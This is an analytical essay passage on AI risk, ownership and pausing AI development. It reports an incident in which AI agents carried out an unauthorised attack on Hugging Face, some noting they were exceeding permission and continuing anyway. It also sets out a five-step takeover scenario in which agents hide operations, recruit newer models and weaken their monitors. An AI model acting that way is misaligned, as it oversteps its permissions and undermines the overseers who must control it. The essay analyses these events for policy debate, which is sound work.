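### What the incidents show about extinction

The Hugging Face attack shows that AI agents can take serious unauthorised actions without being told to or given a harmful goal. It also shows that many copies of a model can cooperate on a project of their own. Some agents wrote that they were probably exceeding their permission but carried on, while others refused to take part.

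The attack does not show that AI wants to kill people or can take over the world. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's account of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans, and they caused little tangible damage. OpenAI also believes that ordinary precautions would have helped a lot. In later tests, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise its systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These figures are reassuring, but OpenAI calculated them after the attack, when it knew what to look for, and the next incident may look different.

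One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, is much more alarmed. In Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She imagines the rest happening roughly like this:

1. Agents keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.
2. They recruit newer models and weaken the systems that watch them.
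3. The company hands over more and more of its work, until the agents control how it builds AI.
4. Governments and armies come to depend on the results.
5. The agents seize power.

She thinks the first step may be possible within six months. Her percentage is hard to interpret because nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover, and a reader of her post suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to finish a task. But she is right to worry that later agents may leave less evidence. OpenAI could reconstruct what these agents did because they made little effort to hide from people.

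The incidents should therefore make people more worried about loss of control, but they don't show how likely extinction is. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, which is a personal judgement like Hubinger's. More thorough investigations would help more than further estimates, and a public owner would need their findings too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to find out whether agents in such cases would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused them to misbehave.

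### Four risks under four arrangements

The table below compares private and public control at two speeds of development. "Public" means a public body decides what to build and doesn't just own shares. "Slow" means a law stops frontier models from improving faster than researchers can make them safe, while everyone keeps using the existing ones.

| | Private and fast | Private and slow | Public and fast | Public and slow |
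|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | New abilities reach attackers before defenders are ready | Defenders get time, but companies still need customers | The state can keep dangerous models closed, or use them itself | More time and no need for sales, but the state can still misuse AI |
| Loss of control | Rivalry shortens testing | Time for safety work, if companies do it | Same technical problem, with states racing instead of companies | Best chance of a solution, without a guarantee |
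| Concentrated power | A few companies pull further ahead | The same companies stay in charge | Power moves to the government before anyone can check it | Time to build checks, if the government allows them |
| Job loss | Owners keep most of the gains and workers have little time | More time to bargain, with the same owners | The public can share the gains, but jobs still go quickly | Shared gains and time to adjust, but the benefits come later |

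The risk of misuse depends on both how fast AI is developed and who owns it. A company in a race has reason to sell a new ability before hospitals and banks have fixed the weaknesses it exposes, because a rival may sell it first. Slowing down gives hospitals and banks time to fix them, but the company still makes its money by selling access. A public body could afford to keep a dangerous model to itself. But it could also use the model to attack other countries or spy on its own citizens, and a race between states would give it more reason to. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Human involvement rules out some accidents, but a human can still order an attack. A slower public programme would be under less pressure to use its models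 for attacks or spying, but it still could.

Preventing loss of control mostly takes time and knowledge. Competing private companies fall further behind their rivals with every week they spend on testing. If a law slowed all of them equally, testing would put them at less of a disadvantage, but outsiders would have to check that they used the time for safety and not just to prepare the next model. A public laboratory in a hurry wouldn't have shareholders to satisfy, but it would face the same technical problem and could also face a foreign rival. A slow public laboratory has the best chance of solving the problem if it can recruit good researchers. If it can't, the public might be safer with slow private companies and strict inspectors.

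Of the dangers of advanced AI, concentrated power is the one for which ownership matters most, and the one that public ownership could worsen most. Matthew Butterick, a writer and lawyer, argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI could erode democracy by amplifying the concentration of capital, even if it never malfunctions and nobody has bad intentions. This danger is clearest when private companies develop AI quickly. Slower private development would leave the same people in charge but give the public more time to respond. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, says in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that anyone who could steer a superintelligence would have enormous power, and that states might want this too. Leicht prefers several private companies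 to a government or a single monopolist, because they have to compete for staff and customers. His concern about government is reasonable if a state takes over AI quickly, before courts and legislators have any way to restrain it. Slow public development would give them time to find one, but a government that benefited from having no restraints might not cooperate.

The journalist Garrison Lovely says in This Is Hell!'s *Can Humanity Survive AI?* that an AI able to do most work would leave fewer jobs and more production, making it a political question who gets the surplus. Under fast private development, the owners would probably keep most of it, and a clerk could lose her job before her union had written its demands. Slower private development would give the union more time, but the owners would have the same legal right to the profits. Fast public development could pay the clerk a share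 of the profits, as Sanders's wealth fund is meant to, but wouldn't save her job. Slow public development could pay her a share and save her job, but she would wait longer for cheaper services and a shorter week.

Public ownership therefore mainly addresses concerns about power and income, while slowing development mainly addresses misuse and loss of control. Left-accelerationists who rely only on ownership have no way to deal with an AI that ignores its owner, and delay alone leaves supporters of a pause without an answer to Butterick's argument.

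### Lovely's argument that competition is the danger

Lovely thinks the two problems have the same cause. His 2024 Jacobin cover story, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, appeared more than two years before the Hugging Face attack. He argued that companies were spending vast sums to make AI more capable, independent and profitable while admitting that it might kill everyone. A machine that could do a person's job would be an ideal employee, since it would never join a union or ask for wages. He thought the most important division was between people who want AI to be more profitable and people who want it to be more humane, rather than between those worried about extinction and those worried about present harms.

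His 2026 book *Obsolete* develops this into a position he calls "reformer". According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), reformers think present harms and possible catastrophes come from the same "competitive pressure, concentrated power, and a staggering lack of accountability". If they are right, limiting corporate power is also a safety policy, and people who want to stop chatbots from harming teenagers should want many of the same laws as people who fear extinction.

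The companies' statements support the point about competition. OpenAI said its September pause hurt it competitively, and in November it asked for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones. Lovely also argues in Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?* that self-regulation isn't enough, and OpenAI's failure to act on its own warning signs is good evidence for that.

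However, competitive pressure and concentrated power are different problems, and fixing one can make the other worse. Breaking OpenAI into three companies would reduce its power but add two competitors to the race, while merging all the laboratories would end the race but concentrate their power in one company. Amodei's plan for pacing has the same problem, because he wants limited exemptions from antitrust law so that companies can cooperate on safety. Lovely's argument therefore supports rules that bind every developer, such as inspections, liability and limits on training, better than it supports breaking up companies.

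Profit also isn't the only motive. Lovely's article opens with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who reportedly called efforts to protect human consciousness from AI "speciesist", and the AI pioneer Richard Sutton, who told Lovely that human understanding could continue without "meat humans". People who believe this might build a successor to humanity in a public laboratory too. Governments can also be careless, even though they have no shareholders. The state-owned reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a safety test in 1986, after Soviet officials had failed to warn the operators of a known fault in its design. Lovely gives left-accelerationists a strong reason to regulate AI companies, but a public owner would need no less supervision.

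### The replies that the danger is speculative or an advertisement

Supporters of e/acc say that catastrophe is speculative and that delay does certain harm, such as the deaths Andreessen attributes to it. The first claim is no longer convincing about loss of control in general, because several companies have now lost control of their agents. It is more reasonable about extinction. Cotra's scenario needs five things to happen. If each had a 60% chance once the one before it had happened, the chance of all five would be

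0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08, or 8%.

At 30% each, it would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. An e/acc supporter can fairly say that nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. But in the earlier example of a million deaths a year, a one-year pause would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.0125 percentage points, about a twentieth of 0.24%. Opponents of a pause therefore have to show that the danger is tiny or that a pause wouldn't reduce it, because uncertainty about the danger isn't enough to justify their position.

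Computer security provides a better argument for speed. OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites rely on, and its developers have released a corrected version. The Free Beacon essay argues that countries already under constant cyberattack need AI to find such weaknesses before their enemies do. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to soon be as capable as those involved in its own incident. If so, defenders can't wait for the danger to pass. But they can repair many flaws with today's models, and a pause on stronger ones would give them time to catch up.

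Sceptics distrust these warnings because they come partly from people who sell AI. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* compares talk of extinction to older apocalyptic stories, in which a prophet warns of a coming event and a time of suffering follows. The resemblance is a good reason to be careful with vivid scenarios, but it doesn't show that a particular warning is false. Bourgon replies that the heads of the AI companies were worried before they ran them, and that people who only wanted to make money and avoid government interference wouldn't talk about extinction. His reply is less convincing when applied to individual statements. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's AI chief, Alexander Wang, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it. He was warning the public but also telling investors that Meta's technology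 works.

The attack on Hugging Face is much harder to explain as promotion, because Hugging Face was the victim and disclosed the attack before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. METR and Redwood took no payment for their investigation. A sceptic can still object that they worked mainly from transcripts OpenAI gave them and covered only one week, or that the incident was a failure to monitor dangerous software. That last objection may well be right, and it would support stricter regulation of OpenAI whether or not its models are on the way to superintelligence.

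### Whether states could agree on a pause

A good case for slowing down AI is of little use if nobody can arrange a slowdown. Public opinion is less of an obstacle than it was. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, which found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast and 8% think too slow. The post also uses game theory to explain why a slowdown by one country doesn't work.

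A simple example with invented scores gives the idea. Suppose a government scores 3 if both countries slow down, 1 if both race and 0 if it slows down alone. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the other country keeps its promise, so that slowing down is worth 3*p* on average. If racing alone scores 2, because an AI that nobody can control is a poor prize, then racing is worth

2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*.

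Slowing down is better whenever *p* is above one half, so inspections that make cheating visible could be enough. But if the government scores racing alone at 4, racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 3*p* it gets from slowing down. That government would cheat however much it trusted the other, unless the treaty punished it.

Trump sounds closer to the government with the higher score. He told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. His administration has still agreed to some cooperation with China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two countries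 to compare methods for testing models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week before the summit, it was unclear whether the alert channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). None of this slows AI down, but exchanging incident reports would give governments practice in being honest with each other.

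Verifying a pause is difficult because the same data centre can train a new model or run an old one, and the two can look alike from outside. More than two dozen researchers proposed a way round this in October. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, describe it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but aren't practical for training. Inspectors could then concentrate on the few companies that dominate chip production.

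This is a clever idea because it moves inspection from software to factories. Governments would still have to monitor or retire the training chips that companies already own, and China's chipmakers would have to take part. Holliday adds that the new chips could be set to run only approved models. That would give whoever approved the models a great deal of power, and Srnicek and Andreessen would both have reason to object.

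People often compare a pause to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the writer Sebastian Mallaby did in proposing an equivalent for AI. The Free Beacon essay rejects the comparison because of that treaty's record. The comparison offers some support to both sides. Advanced chips are hard to make and easier to track than software, much as enriched uranium is harder to obtain than knowledge of the physics behind the bomb. But a copied model fits on a few disks, and a country that gives up frontier AI may lose economic growth as well as a weapon. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

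Leicht points out that one country outside a treaty could attract the money, chips and researchers that left the countries that signed it. He doubts that the United States has enough influence over its allies or China to prevent this. He is probably right about the next few years, although the risk depends on whether the country can get chips, since a small, rich state without advanced chips would not be a very useful refuge.

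### A halt that a left-accelerationist could accept

The consistent position for a left-accelerationist is to halt AI systems that fail tests for loss of control or severe misuse, and to develop other technology faster in the meantime, rather than stop all AI or let companies race. This would fit the manifesto's demand for collective self-mastery better than owning a machine that nobody can control. The halt would apply to public laboratories as well as private ones, because a government can lose control of an AI as easily as OpenAI did.

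Parts of such a policy have already been proposed. Amodei favours checkpoints: once a model reaches a defined level of capability, it must show certain safety properties before its developer can continue. Altman and Brockman want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards before it passes each threshold. Both plans come from people who run AI companies, so a left-accelerationist would want a public body to set the thresholds and independent evaluators to run the tests. Left-accelerationists would also want the government to use the halt to change who controls the laboratories, since the table gives little reason to expect that delay alone would change this.

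Meanwhile, public money could go into adapting existing models for schools and hospitals, and into specialised systems like AlphaFold 2, which can't break into a company's computers. Unions could bargain over the AI already used in workplaces. The ten-year chip proposal would allow much of this, although a strict version would make it hard for public institutions to train their own large models.

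The most useful systems may also be the most dangerous. A general model that can run a laboratory's experiments without supervision probably has many of the skills it would need to do harm elsewhere, and full automation may depend on such models. If no developer ever passed the tests, the halt would in practice become a permanent ban, and left-accelerationists would have to achieve the shorter working week they want with existing AI.
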